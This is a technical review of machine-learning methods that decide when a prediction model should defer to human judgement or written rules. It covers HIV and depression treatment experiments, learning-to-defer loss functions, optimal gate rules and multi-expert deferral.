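The preferential mixtures relied on the rule about 10 points more than the ordinary mixture, and their AUC was 0.05 higher. Their intervals don't overlap the ordinary mixture's. Their lead over the best learning-to-defer method is smaller, and the log-barrier interval touches that method's.

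The paper doesn't spell out the HIV rule or report how often it returned "not applicable". Its introduction mentions guidelines for first- and second-line treatment, but these patients had all received at least three treatments, so such guidelines may not have covered many of them. The soft human share includes gate values for patients with no applicable rule, so a share of 62% could mean a much smaller influence on the predictions.

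### The depression experiment

About two thirds of people with major depression do not recover fully on their first treatment, and doctors sometimes add an antipsychotic, a drug mainly used for psychosis. The task in the second experiment was to predict which patients would receive one. The patients were 18 to 80 years old and had been prescribed an antidepressant between March 2008 and December 2017. The dataset had only 3,865 patients but 1,680 features, which were gender, race, and codes for diagnoses and procedures.

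The rule predicted an antipsychotic for patients with anxiety or insomnia and no antipsychotic for patients who were overweight. The paper doesn't specify what the rule predicted for overweight patients with anxiety or insomnia.

| Method | AUC | Soft human share |
|---|---|---|
| Model only (logistic regression) | 0.70 (0.69–0.71) | 0% |
| Ordinary mixture | 0.71 (0.70–0.71) | 31.4% |
| Preferential mixture, log barrier | 0.72 (0.71–0.73) | 48.3% |
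| Preferential mixture, projected gradient | 0.72 (0.71–0.72) | 45.1% |

Pradier and colleagues left out the learning-to-defer methods, which they had trouble training on this dataset, probably because it had so many features. The differences in AUC are too small to show that either mixture predicts better than the model alone. The human share rose by 14 to 17 points, which is much larger than the uncertainty in the figures.

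The rule alone had an accuracy of 49.87%. Always predicting the more common of the two outcomes would be right at least half the time, so the rule did no better than that if its accuracy covers all patients. The paper doesn't explain how patients were scored when the rule didn't apply to them.

An AUC of 0.72 may seem odd for a mixture that gives such a rule a weight of nearly one half. Suppose the gate value were 0.48 for everyone. A patient for whom the rule predicts an antipsychotic would score 0.48 + 0.52f, where f is the model's probability, and a patient for whom it predicts none would score 0.52f. The second patient could rank above the first only if the model's probability for the second were more than 0.92 higher. The rule would therefore almost completely determine the order of any two patients for whom its predictions differed.

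Since the AUC did not fall, the gate may have given the rule less weight where it was wrong, as intended. Or the rule may have given no answer for many patients, whose gate values could then rise without affecting any prediction. The paper doesn't report how many patients had anxiety, insomnia or excess weight, so the published figures don't show which explanation is right.

Weak performance is unsurprising for such a rule. Lage, Pradier and colleagues (2022), in *Do clinicians follow heuristics in prescribing antidepressants?*, examined the records of 45,955 patients at two academic medical centres over the same years. Several features, including being overweight or underweight and sexual dysfunction, changed the odds of receiving particular antidepressants by at least 10%. A 10% increase in odds raises a probability of 30% to about 32%. Psychiatrists and other doctors applied the heuristics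 similarly, but the effects were modest, and the researchers concluded that other factors mattered more. They studied the choice of antidepressant, not the addition of an antipsychotic, but if heuristics have similarly small effects there, a rule that always answers yes or no will often be wrong.

### Accuracy at different human shares

The AUCs in the tables appear to describe soft mixtures. Pradier and colleagues also measured the accuracy of hard versions, using many gate thresholds and many cut-offs for the final prediction. Plotting accuracy against the hard human share gives a curve for each method.

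These curves are a fairer test than the soft shares alone, because lowering the threshold can raise any mixture's hard human share. A preference is useful only if it improves accuracy at the same share or raises the share without reducing accuracy.

In the HIV experiment, both preferential versions were more accurate than the ordinary mixture at various human shares, but all the methods performed about equally at 60%, which is close to the soft share that preferential training produced. A hospital that wanted the rule to decide about 60% of cases outright would therefore gain little from preferential training, despite its higher AUC.

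In the depression experiment, the researchers averaged the curves over ten random starts and report that the preferential mixtures reached better combinations of accuracy and human share. The accuracy axis of their plot runs only from about 50% to 67.5%, so even the better mixtures were wrong about roughly one patient in three.

### Reading the gates

The next table lists the ten gate weights the paper reports for the preferential mixture in each experiment, averaged over ten random starts. A positive weight means more reliance on the rule. The number after ± appears to be the standard deviation across starts.

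| HIV feature | Weight | Depression feature | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD4 count (immune cells) | +0.0359 ± 0.022 | Subsequent hospital care | −0.0202 ± 0.0043 |
| Viral load at baseline | −0.0236 ± 0.027 | Recurrent major depression | −0.0115 ± 0.0075 |
| High adherence | +0.0151 ± 0.030 | Psychiatric examination | −0.0110 ± 0.0107 |
| Number of earlier treatment lines | +0.0150 ± 0.001 | Office or outpatient visit | +0.0103 ± 0.0041 |
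| Pregnancy | +0.076 ± 0.007 | Depressive disorder | −0.0070 ± 0.0112 |
| Mutation 184V | −0.0055 ± 0.016 | General medical examination | +0.0068 ± 0.0022 |
| Black race | −0.0035 ± 0.002 | Type II diabetes | +0.0061 ± 0.0022 |
| Lamivudine (HIV drug) | −0.0026 ± 0.001 | Hypertension | +0.0037 ± 0.0016 |
| Anaemia | +0.0025 ± 0.003 | Anxiety state | −0.0035 ± 0.0046 |
| Lipodystrophy (abnormal body fat) | +0.0012 ± 0.007 | Trazodone (antidepressant) | −0.0034 ± 0.0083 |

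The paper interprets the HIV gate as relying more on the rule for patients with high CD4 counts, good adherence, pregnancy, or other conditions and side effects such as lipodystrophy. It concludes that human judgement is preferable for patients with such complications. For the depression gate, it highlights diabetes and hypertension, both risk factors for heart disease, and suggests using this information to refine the rule.

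Much of the interpretation of the HIV gate's weights is unstable, because for five of the ten features the spread between training runs is larger than the weight itself. If the weights vary roughly normally, about 3 in 10 runs would give adherence a negative weight, and more than 4 in 10 would do the same for lipodystrophy. A hospital would use one trained gate, which could support the opposite conclusion about these patients.

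The weight for pregnancy is probably a misprint. The other weights are listed in order of size, and pregnancy comes between 0.0150 and 0.0055, where 0.0076 would fit. As printed, it is the largest weight in the list and more than ten times its spread. At 0.0076, it would be about equal to its spread, and readers could conclude little from it about pregnant patients.

The most stable HIV weight, at 15 times its spread, is for the number of earlier treatment lines. The gate relied more on the rule for patients who had been through more treatments. The gate in Parbhoo and colleagues' mixture also sent patients with long histories to the simpler of its two experts. The tasks and experts differ, but both results fit the idea that a flexible model performs worse on patients who resemble few others.

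The diabetes and hypertension weights are also more than twice their spread, possibly because both conditions are common in overweight people, for whom the rule predicts no antipsychotic. Anxiety, for which the rule predicts an antipsychotic, has a negative weight in both the ordinary and the preferential gate. The part of the rule about body weight may therefore predict prescriptions better than the part about anxiety, though the anxiety weight in the preferential gate is smaller in magnitude than its spread.

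The lists also change between the two training steps. In the HIV experiment, the ordinary and preferential lists have no features in common. The largest weights in the ordinary gate are for the count of CD8 cells, another type of immune cell (+0.161 ± 0.014), and a mutation called 67N (−0.116 ± 0.002). In the depression experiment, seven of the ten features appear in both lists, but the weight for office visits changes from −0.012 to +0.010.

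Some change is expected, because only the second step favours the rule for reasons other than accuracy. The first step's weights are therefore better evidence of where the rule predicts well. A feature that appears only after the second step may just be common among patients for whom the rule and the model predict equally well, or for whom no rule applies.

Pradier and colleagues say that most features for general patient care have negative weights in both depression lists, and they interpret this as more reliance on the rule when such records are absent. The pattern of negative weights holds for the ordinary gate, but the preferential gate has negative weights for hospital care and psychiatric examinations and positive weights for office visits and general medical examinations.

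The lists also don't contain enough information to calculate a gate value. The effect of a weight depends on the feature's scale, and the paper doesn't report how the features were scaled. Suppose the depression features are all 0 or 1 and the gate has no constant term, as in the published formula. A patient with all ten features in the ordinary list would have a gate value of 0.46, but the average over all patients was 0.31. Something else must account for the lower average, such as a constant, features that count visits, or many small weights on the other 1,670 features. A clinician can see the direction of the listed weights, but not how much they affect the routing of a particular patient.

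### Why the preference might improve the AUC

The AUC of the HIV mixture rose from 0.69 to 0.74 with preferential training, although one would expect such training to leave performance the same or slightly worse.

The ordinary mixture may have been badly trained, or the pull towards a fixed rule may have acted as regularisation, keeping the preferential mixture from fitting noise in the training data. The HIV dataset has about 96 patients per feature, so a logistic model has little scope to overfit, and poor training seems more likely. The depression dataset has only 2.3 patients per feature, which makes regularisation more plausible, but there the AUC rose by just 0.01. A third possibility is that the ranking of the predictions improved while their cross-entropy did not.

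The training loss after each step would help distinguish these explanations. If it fell during the second step, the ordinary mixture was not fully trained. If it rose while performance on new patients improved, regularisation would be more likely. The paper doesn't report these losses or the result of training the ordinary mixture for longer. The HIV experiment therefore shows that adding the preference did no harm, but not that relying on human rules improves prediction.

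### Comparisons that are missing

The paper lists the human expert alone among its baselines, but neither results table includes it. The text gives the expert rule's accuracy for depression but no figure for HIV, so a reader can't tell whether the mixture improved much on the rule for HIV treatment.

A simpler way to combine a rule with a model is to use the rule's output as one of the model's inputs. In *Investigation of Expert Rule Bases, Logistic Regression, and Non-Linear Machine Learning Techniques*, Prosperi, Altmann and colleagues (2009) fed the output of HIV resistance rules and other patient information into a logistic regression, which made its performance comparable to that of fully data-driven methods. This would have been a natural baseline, because the ordinary mixture's gain over logistic regression, from 0.64 to 0.69, may come from having the rule's answer available rather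 than from routing patients.

Comparing the preferential mixture with a fixed average would test the routing more directly. If giving the rule a weight of 0.62 for every patient produced the same AUC, the gate would not be improving AUC. EuResist chose a simple average to combine its three prediction engines, which had a better learning curve than more complex methods.

The model-only baseline is also weak. Logistic regression can't represent interactions between features unless somebody adds them, whereas a mixture can represent some of them through its gate. *Machine Learning in HIV Care and Antiretroviral Therapy* (2026), a review, found that random forests were the most common method in the studies it covered, and suggests this may be because they can handle non-linear relationships. A random forest with no human rule might match or exceed the mixture's AUC, in which case the preference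 would have a disadvantage that the published comparison doesn't show.

### Outcomes, prescriptions and clinicians

The HIV outcome is a short-term medical result. Parbhoo and colleagues' similarity model scored 2.2 on their five-year measure when they trained it for immediate success and 9.5 when they trained it for long-term results. A treatment that works now can lead to mutations that make later drugs ineffective. Early success is still informative, since EuResist reports that its system predicts 24-week outcomes as accurately as 8-week ones without retraining.

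A more serious problem is that the depression label records what clinicians prescribed, not whether the prescription helped. In *Effectiveness of common antidepressants*, models predicted which antidepressant a clinician would prescribe with an AUC of 0.82, but remission with an AUC of only 0.72. The study also estimated that about 1.5 times as many episodes would have ended in remission if every patient had received the best drug for them.

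The gate can therefore show where clinicians depart from a rule, but not whether they were right to do so. Suppose a guideline advises against antipsychotics for overweight patients, but clinicians often prescribe them anyway. The rule will then predict prescriptions badly, and training will give it less weight for these patients, even if following it would have been safer. In this experiment, any benefits of the rule that the labels don't record would not add to the weight it already gets from the model's preference for human expertise.

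Neither experiment tested whether the mixture helps clinicians make decisions. Some of the same researchers tested whether a model's recommendations help clinicians choose antidepressants in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021). They showed 220 clinicians descriptions of patients, some with a model's recommendation and an explanation. The recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices, judged against a consensus of expert psychopharmacologists. The study didn't use a preferential mixture, but it is a reason not to assume that a readable model leads to better treatment.

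Pradier and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks lack written guidelines, that the results depend on the starting point, and that the data may reflect social biases. Such biases could affect the gates as well as the predictions, since race is among the listed gate weights in both experiments.

They also write that human rules were most useful where data were scarce and predictions less accurate, but note that they have no theoretical guarantee of this. The weight for earlier treatment lines is consistent with the claim, but they don't report how much data each region contained or how accurate the model was there. The paper doesn't link to code. Koebler and colleagues later used other datasets and rules, so their experiments don't repeat either clinical experiment.

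### Deferral over a course of treatment

Both experiments treat each prediction as a separate problem, although a treatment decision can affect which options remain later. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) presents a method for such sequences of decisions. Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez had also worked on Preferential Mixture-of-Experts, but the new method's aim is closer to the opposite, because it tries to use human decisions sparingly, only where they improve the long-term result.

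At each visit, the method compares two plans. In one, an automated policy decides now, and in the other the human expert does. After this visit, both plans allow for further deferrals. The system defers if

P(V_auto < V_expert − c) > τ

where each V is the expected total reward of a plan, c is the cost of asking the expert, and τ is a threshold. The researchers estimate the probability by sampling many plausible versions of how the disease develops. Suppose that c is 1, and that in some version the plans are worth 10 and 12. The expert's plan is then better even after subtracting the cost. If this happens in 70 of 100 versions and τ is 0.5, the system defers. It can therefore defer before the patient's condition worsens, if waiting would probably lead to a worse outcome.

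The HIV experiments tested the method on 32,960 EuResist patients in two case studies. In the first, the automated policy used a first-line therapy, and the expert policy switched to the second-line therapy in standard guidelines. In the second, clinical collaborators supplied an alternative first-line therapy for patients with a different subtype of the virus. The expert was again a treatment policy defined in advance, not a doctor assessing each patient.

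| Method | Case 1: value | Case 1: human share | Case 2: value | Case 2: human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated policy only | 5.8 | 0% | 3.3 | 0% |
| Expert policy only | 14.1 | 100% | 5.6 | 100% |
| Learning to defer (Madras and colleagues) | 3.3 | 40.0% | 5.0 | 36.0% |
| Learning to defer (Mozannar and Sontag) | 3.8 | 29.1% | 4.7 | 41.6% |
| Sequential deferral | 14.8 | 34.2% | 8.8 | 46.1% |

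In the first case, sequential deferral matched the expert policy while using it for about a third of decisions; the difference between 14.8 and 14.1 is within the margin of error. In the second, it did clearly better than either policy alone. The two older methods, which consider only the immediate result, did worse than the automated policy alone in the first case. A version of sequential deferral that assumed the disease always behaves the same way deferred in 63% of decisions in the first case and reached a value of only 11.0. That assumption fits HIV badly because the virus evolves in response to drugs.

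Joshi and colleagues explain a deferral differently from a linear gate, by dividing the uncertainty about a patient's outcome into a part that more training data could reduce and a part due to the unpredictability of the disease. At the first deferral for one simulated diabetes patient, the reducible part was only about 1% of the total. A clinician can conclude from this that collecting more data would help little, and that any improvement would have to come from the choice of treatment. They did not compare their method with Preferential Mixture-of-Experts, which cannot account for later decisions.

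## Learning to defer: sending each case to whoever is likelier to be right

Two of the baselines in the HIV experiment were learning-to-defer methods. They give no preference to the human, so the gate should choose whoever is more likely to be right. The best gate for this purpose has a simple form, and adding a preference for human judgement changes only one number in it.

### A model that can pass

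*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a two-stage decision system. First, a model receives the features x of a case and either answers or passes. If it passes, an outside decision maker, such as a judge or a doctor, answers using x and any extra information z. The researchers cannot control how this person decides, so they train only the model and the gate that determines whether it passes.

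Training minimises the loss of the whole system:

L = Σ (1 − sₙ) · ℓₙ(model) + sₙ · [ℓₙ(human) + c]

Here sₙ is 1 if the gate passes case n to the human and 0 if it doesn't, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss of an answer, and c is the penalty for deferring. (In the original notation the penalty is a negative number, because ℓ there is a log-probability and the whole sum has a minus sign.) Suppose the model gives the true outcome a probability of 0.6, for a loss of 0.51, and a doctor gives it 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. If c is 0.2, deferring is better because its total loss is 0.31, but if c is 0.5, the total rises to 0.61 and the model should answer.

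The gate must decide whether to defer before anyone knows the outcome. During training, it gives each case a probability of deferral, and the loss averages over the two possible choices. After training, it defers when this probability exceeds one half. Madras and colleagues average the two losses, whereas Pradier and colleagues' mixture averages the two predictions and then calculates the loss. This difference matters for linear gates.

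### Why the model's uncertainty is not enough

Rejection learning, an older approach, applies the same penalty to every case the model declines, regardless of who handles it afterwards. The model therefore declines the cases it is least sure of. Madras and colleagues prove that rejection learning is equivalent to learning to defer if the human's loss is the same for every case.

People are better at some cases than others. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment and a doctor who is even worse at it. Suppose that half of a clinic's cases have no pigment, and that the model gets 70% of these right and the doctor 60%. On the other half, the model gets 80% right and the doctor 95%. The model alone has an accuracy of 75%. If it defers the cases without pigment, which it is less sure of, accuracy falls to 70%. If it defers the other half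 instead, accuracy rises to 82.5%.

Madras and colleagues tested the idea on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, by predicting whether each defendant would reoffend. They used 7,718 cases for training and 3,309 for testing. They simulated the decision maker with a second classifier, which also received data on whether the defendant had reoffended violently. To make the decision maker inconsistent, they flipped its answer with 30% probability for each defendant younger than average. Its error rate, apparently measured before the flips, was 24%, compared with 29% for the model. If its error rate for younger defendants had also been 24%, the flips would have raised it to about 40%. After the flips, the decision maker was less accurate overall than the model.

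At each deferral rate, learning to defer was more accurate than rejection learning. Roughly the first 40% of deferrals improved the system's accuracy, and the best deferring systems outperformed both the decision maker and the model alone. They did so by deferring more often on older defendants, for whom the decision maker was reliable, and less often on younger ones. These systems also had the highest accuracy on their worst-served subgroup, so they did not gain overall accuracy by being less accurate for that subgroup.

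The extra information, which no judge could know in advance, revealed the correct answer for everyone who had reoffended violently. The experiment is good evidence that a gate can learn where a decision maker is unreliable, but not that real judges would improve the predictions.

### The optimal gate

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out which gate makes the fewest errors. Let M(x) be the highest probability that any answer has, given the features x. A model that always picks the likeliest answer is right with probability M(x). Let H(x) be the probability that the human is right about a case with these features. The best gate sends the case to the human if

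H(x) ≥ M(x)

The expected error on a case is 1 − H(x) if the human answers and 1 − M(x) if the model does. The overall error is the average over all cases, and the choice for one case doesn't affect any other, so the gate minimises the overall error by choosing the smaller expected error each time. It therefore defers to the human when H(x) ≥ M(x). If deferring adds a penalty c, measured in errors, the condition becomes H(x) − c ≥ M(x).

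The gate receives only x, so H(x) is an average over everything the human might know that isn't in x. If a doctor is right about 90% of patients with certain test results because she can examine them, H is 0.9 for all of these patients, including the ones she will get wrong.

A common way to approximate the rule is to train a classifier, separately train a second model to predict when the human is right, and compare their confidence. Mozannar and Sontag point out that a classifier trained this way can't adapt to the human. If it is too simple to fit all the cases, it uses part of its limited capacity on cases the human would have handled. They generated 200 artificial datasets with two groups of cases and a human who followed the best possible rule for one of them. Training linear models jointly gave an accuracy 6.4 points higher on average than comparing confidence. The gain appeared only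 when they trained the classifier to ignore the cases the human got right; otherwise the two methods performed about equally.

### Training with a "defer" class

Counting errors gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so training needs a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more class. A network gives a score to each of the K possible answers and to "defer", and a softmax function turns the K + 1 scores into positive numbers p that add up to 1. The loss on a case with true answer y is

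L = −ln p(y) − [human is right] · ln p(defer)

where the bracket is 1 if the human was right about this case and 0 if not. When the human was wrong, only the first term remains, and increasing p(y) pushes p(defer) down. When the human was right, the loss rewards both the true answer and deferral.

Averaged over many cases with the same features, −ln p(y) has a weight equal to the probability of y, and −ln p(defer) has a weight of H. The weights of the answers add up to 1, so all the weights together add up to 1 + H. A weighted sum of this kind is smallest when each p is proportional to its weight:

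p(y) = P(y | x) / (1 + H) and p(defer) = H / (1 + H)

Suppose two answers have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the human is right 80% of the time. The weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8, so the network's outputs should be 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44. "Defer" has the largest output exactly when H exceeds M, as the optimal rule requires. This surrogate is consistent, meaning that minimising it over all possible functions produces the optimal gate and model.

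Mozannar and Sontag also tested the method with recorded human answers. About fifty people had labeled each of 10,000 small photographs, choosing from ten labels, and the researchers drew one person's answer at random for each photograph. These answers were right 95.2% of the time. The deferring system sent 48% of the photographs to people and was right 96.3% of the time, while the system that compared confidence sent 21% to people and was right 95.1% of the time. The people and the model complemented each other only when the training took the people into account.

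The task was to detect hate speech and offensive language in a dataset of 24,783 tweets. A simulated expert knew the correct label 75% of the time for tweets in African-American English and 90% of the time for the rest, and guessed otherwise. The learned gate was 92.9% accurate, against 92.4% for comparing confidence and 93.2% for a gate given the expert's error rates. Deferral could also make the system less fair than either the expert or the classifier alone. When the expert was equally good on both kinds of tweet, the false-positive rates on the two kinds differed by 0.03 for the expert, 0.23 for the classifier and 0.45 for the system that compared confidence.

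### When the stated probabilities are wrong

A hospital might want to know how likely the doctor is to be right, as well as where to send the case. Rearranging the formula for p(defer) gives this probability as H = p(defer) / (1 − p(defer)). But the softmax can output a p(defer) above one half, and an output of 0.6 implies that the doctor is right 150% of the time. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found such impossible values for 39.4% of test images in a simulation with ten classes.

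Their alternative trains K + 1 separate yes-or-no classifiers. K of them each predict whether one answer is correct, and the last predicts whether the human will be right. The loss is the sum of their cross-entropies and is also consistent. The last classifier estimates H directly, and its estimate always lies between 0 and 1. In the same simulation, the average gap between the predicted and actual frequency of correct human answers was 3.0%, compared with 7.6% for the softmax version with impossible values cut to 1. Accuracy was as good or better on skin lesions, galaxies and hate speech. The disadvantage is that the probabilities of the K answers no longer have to add to 1.

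### Adding a preference for the human

The same reasoning gives the best gate for a designer who wants the largest human share that an accuracy budget allows. Let D(x) = M(x) − H(x) be the model's advantage on a case, and let r(x) be 1 if the gate sends the case to the human and 0 if it doesn't. The accuracy of the system is then

average of M(x) − average of r(x) · D(x)

Each case the human receives adds the same amount to the human share but costs D(x) in accuracy. The designer should therefore send the cheapest cases first, starting with those where D is negative and the human is better, and stop when the budget runs out. Any other order wastes accuracy: if a gate sends the human a case with D = 0.20 and leaves the model one with D = 0.05, swapping them keeps the human share the same and increases accuracy. The best gate sends a case to the human if

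M(x) − H(x) ≤ t

where the tolerance t depends on the budget. If many cases lie exactly at the threshold, the gate may have to send only some of them. With t = 0 this is Mozannar and Sontag's gate. A positive t has the same effect as a negative deferral cost, as if the designer paid the system t for each case the human handled. It also states the price of the preference, because the last cases sent to the human cost t correct answers each.

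In the example with 100 patients, the model's advantage is 0 in group A, 25 points in group B and −10 points in group C. With a tolerance of zero, the gate sends groups A and C to the rule, so the human share is 70% with no loss of accuracy. Raising the tolerance to 5, 10 or 20 points changes nothing, because no group has an advantage in that range. At 25 points, the patients in group B also become eligible for the rule. If overall accuracy may fall by at most one point, the gate can send four of them to the rule, and if it may fall by 7.5 points, the gate can send all 30.

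Group A also shows that the treatment of ties can matter a lot. Mozannar and Sontag give ties to the human, while Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) give them to the model in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*. Both rules are optimal, but in this example the first sends 70% of cases to the human and the second sends 20%.

A tolerance requires good estimates of M and H on the same scale, so calibration matters more here than in ordinary deferral. The raw softmax outputs are unsuitable because a fixed threshold on them can treat two cases differently even when the model's advantage is the same. For example, the model's advantage is 10 points both when M is 0.9 and H is 0.8 and when M is 0.4 and H is 0.3, but the ideal outputs differ by 0.056 in the first case and 0.077 in the second.

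Mozannar and Sontag's loss includes a setting, α, that has a similar effect to a tolerance. It multiplies the first term whenever the human was right. With α below 1, the weight of each answer falls by (1 − α) times the probability that this answer is correct and the human gives it. Suppose the likeliest answer has a probability of 0.9, and the human is right 80% of the time whatever the true answer is. With α = 0.5, the weight of the likeliest answer falls from 0.9 to 0.54. This is less than the 0.8 for "defer", so the human gets the case even though the model is 10 percentage points more likely to be right. Researchers usually choose α for accuracy on validation data, but it also changes the share of cases sent to the human, and the implied tolerance varies from case to case.

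The threshold rule assumes that the gate can take any form and the model always picks the most likely answer. Preferential Mixture-of-Experts uses a linear gate and limits the cross-entropy instead of the number of errors, so its gates only approximate this rule.

### Perfect linear pairs that training can miss

Consistency concerns training over all possible functions, but a gate has to be simple for people to read it. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied the case where both the gate and the model are linear. They generated artificial data with 30 features in which the human was always right on one side of a flat boundary and a linear model was always right on the other, so a perfect pair of gate and model existed.

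| Training method | Accuracy, perfect pair exists | Accuracy, no perfect pair |
|---|---|---|
| "Defer" class (Mozannar and Sontag) | 89.1% | 82.8% |
| Separate yes-or-no classifiers (Verma and Nalisnick) | 91.8% | 83.9% |
| Comparing confidence | 91.8% | 83.6% |
| Mixture of experts (Madras and colleagues) | 99.2% | 77.4% |
| New surrogate (Mozannar and colleagues) | 97.9% | 87.9% |

According to the paper's text, all earlier approaches failed to find a good pair, but these results show that the mixture-of-experts loss found an almost perfect one. But it did badly on the other data. It also reached only 55.0% accuracy on photographs where a simulated expert knew five of the ten classes and guessed the rest. The expert alone would score about 55%, so the gate may have deferred every photograph.

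The loss with the "defer" class misses perfect pairs because it keeps asking the model for the right answer even when the human has given it. If the human is always right in some region, the term −ln p(y) still pulls the linear model towards the cases there, and away from those it needs to get right. The new surrogate removes this pull:

L = −2 ln( p(y) + [human is right] · p(defer) )

When the human is right, the system can make the loss small through either term. If a perfect pair exists, minimising this loss finds it, a property called realizable consistency.

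The sum inside the logarithm is the probability that the whole system answers correctly. Pradier and colleagues' ordinary mixture also uses the logarithm of such a sum. It is a version of this loss with a separate logistic gate, apart from the factor of 2, the penalty on the gate's weights and patients without an applicable rule. Mozannar and colleagues mention the separate-gate version and found it less accurate than theirs. They group Preferential Mixture-of-Experts with the loss of Madras and colleagues, but its formula is closer to Mozannar and colleagues' surrogate, so the failures of the Madras loss do not automatically apply to it.

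Mozannar and colleagues prove that even when a linear model and gate that make no errors together exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a pair noticeably better than a coin toss. The result holds unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists think is false. The proof considers a human who always answers 0, so the system answers 1 only if two linear conditions both hold: the gate keeps the case and the model answers 1. Researchers already knew that learning two such conditions from examples is hard, although finding a single linear classifier that separates the data perfectly is easy.

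The theorem also explains why the training loss in preferential routing can't both be convex and always have a perfect pair at its minimum. Gradient descent minimizes a convex loss efficiently, so such a loss would contradict the theorem.

### An exact method for small datasets

For datasets of moderate size, Mozannar and colleagues search for the best linear pair directly with a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. For each training case, rₙ is 1 if the gate defers it, and tₙ is 1 if the model is wrong about it. The program minimises

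Σ φₙ + rₙ · [human is wrong about case n], where φₙ ≥ tₙ − rₙ and φₙ ≥ 0

The variable φₙ equals 1 only if the model is wrong and the gate hasn't deferred the case. Further linear constraints tie rₙ and tₙ to the weights of the gate and the model. On 1,000 artificial cases where the best possible error was 7.5%, the program had a test error of 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for the new surrogate and 21.4% for the best earlier method.

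The program can also include a limit on the human share, equal error rates across groups, or a penalty that keeps the weights small. To prefer the human, it could maximise Σ rₙ instead of minimising the errors, with the error sum above kept below a fixed limit. The objective and constraints would still be linear. This would give the linear gate with the highest human share on the training data within that error limit, without the log barriers and starting points used in preferential training.

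The main obstacle is the size of the program, which needs two binary variables for each case. If every patient were used for training, the depression dataset, with 3,865 patients, would need about 7,700 binary variables, and the HIV dataset about 73,600. A program that fits the training data exactly can also overfit, especially with 1,680 features for so few patients.

These results mean that a readable gate can be inaccurate for two reasons. A linear gate may be too simple for the task, or training may have missed a good linear gate. Only the first problem comes from requiring the gate to be readable. Running the exact program on a sample of the data would help distinguish them. If training missed a better gate, the weights of the one it found are also poor evidence of where human judgement works well. This is a practical concern because the HIV gate's weights varied greatly between starting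 points.

The form of the gate also affects how easy it is to interpret. A clinician can read a separate logistic gate as a single list of weights. In the "defer" class design, the gate defers only if the "defer" score exceeds the score of every answer, so even with linear scores and two possible answers, a reader has to check two conditions, each with its own list of weights.

The methods differed much less on data with real human answers. On hate speech, the new surrogate had an accuracy of 92.4%, while a gate that deferred when the model was unsure had 92.6%. That gate was also the most accurate method on the three noisiest of four sets of distorted photographs. Its threshold was chosen to maximise the accuracy of the whole system, so it took some account of how good the people were. Uncertainty-based deferral fails only when the human is weak where the model is unsure, and these datasets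 may contain few such cases. Mozannar and colleagues recommend that users try comparing confidence first.

### Newer losses, several experts and uncertain gates

Mozannar and colleagues left open whether a surrogate could be both consistent and realizable-consistent. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) presents losses with both properties. The computational difficulty remains, because a guarantee that a loss's minimum is a perfect pair doesn't provide a fast way to find it.

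Later work mostly deals with several human or artificial experts. The optimal rule barely changes, with the gate comparing the model to the expert most likely to be right, but training becomes harder. With one "defer" class per expert, each ideal output is a probability of being right divided by 1 + H₁ + H₂ + … Suppose M is 0.9 and there are ten experts who are each right 80% of the time. The divisor is 9, so the ideal outputs are 0.100 for the most likely answer and 0.089 for each expert. With one expert, they would be 0.500 and 0.444. Adding nine copies of the same expert doesn't change the best decision, but it makes the difference between these outputs five times smaller.

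Montreuil and colleagues show that this loss also weights each training case by one plus the number of experts who were right about it. If six of eight experts were right, the case counts seven times as much as in ordinary training. Training therefore concentrates on easy cases, where nearly everyone is right and the choice of expert matters least. An earlier remedy rewards only the correct expert with the highest current score, but it pushes down the scores of all the other correct experts, so a specialist who starts with a slightly lower score may never recover.

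Their own method uses a softmax for the answers and a separate yes-or-no classifier for each expert. Unlike Verma and Nalisnick's version, it keeps proper probabilities for the answers. It also estimates M and each H on their natural scales, which a tolerance for preferential routing requires. They prove a bound on how many excess errors can remain when the training loss is close to its minimum. The bound contains the constant max(2√2, √(2J/λ)), where J is the number of experts and λ is the total weight of their part of the loss. With λ fixed at 1, the constant is 4.5 for 10 experts and 8.9 for 40. If λ grows in proportion to J, the constant stays the same. They report that, of the methods they compared, only theirs both remained stable as they added experts and improved on the classifier alone on every real dataset.

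In *Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers let the gate consult more than one expert. One version sets the number of experts for each case based on the case's difficulty, the experts' quality and the cost of consulting them. *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (2025) reports that, on two image datasets, varying the number gave higher accuracy at a lower cost than consulting either one expert or a fixed number.

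Other researchers use conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses this method to defer cases without a trained gate or joint training. If the set contains only one label, the model's answer stands. Otherwise, a suitable expert receives the case. But the decision to defer again depends only on the model's uncertainty, so the system will defer such cases even if every available expert is weak on them.

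Fang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, apply conformal prediction to the gate itself. Their gate can return "defer", "don't defer" or both, where "both" means that the data don't settle who is likelier to be right. They report safer decisions on tasks including image and hate speech classification. A designer who prefers human judgement could send these uncertain cases to the human. This would be more cautious than a fixed tolerance, because it would use the human only where the evidence for the model is weak.

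### Can a good model crowd out the human?

An obvious objection to relying on human expertise is that a flexible enough model will eventually make the human unnecessary. The optimal gate makes this objection precise for written rules. A rule g uses the same features as the model, so its chance of being right is the probability of the answer it gives, which can't exceed M(x), the probability of the most likely answer. If a model always picked the most likely answer, the rule could at best tie with it. In the example with 100 patients, the rule can beat the trained model in group C only because the model doesn't always pick the most likely answer.

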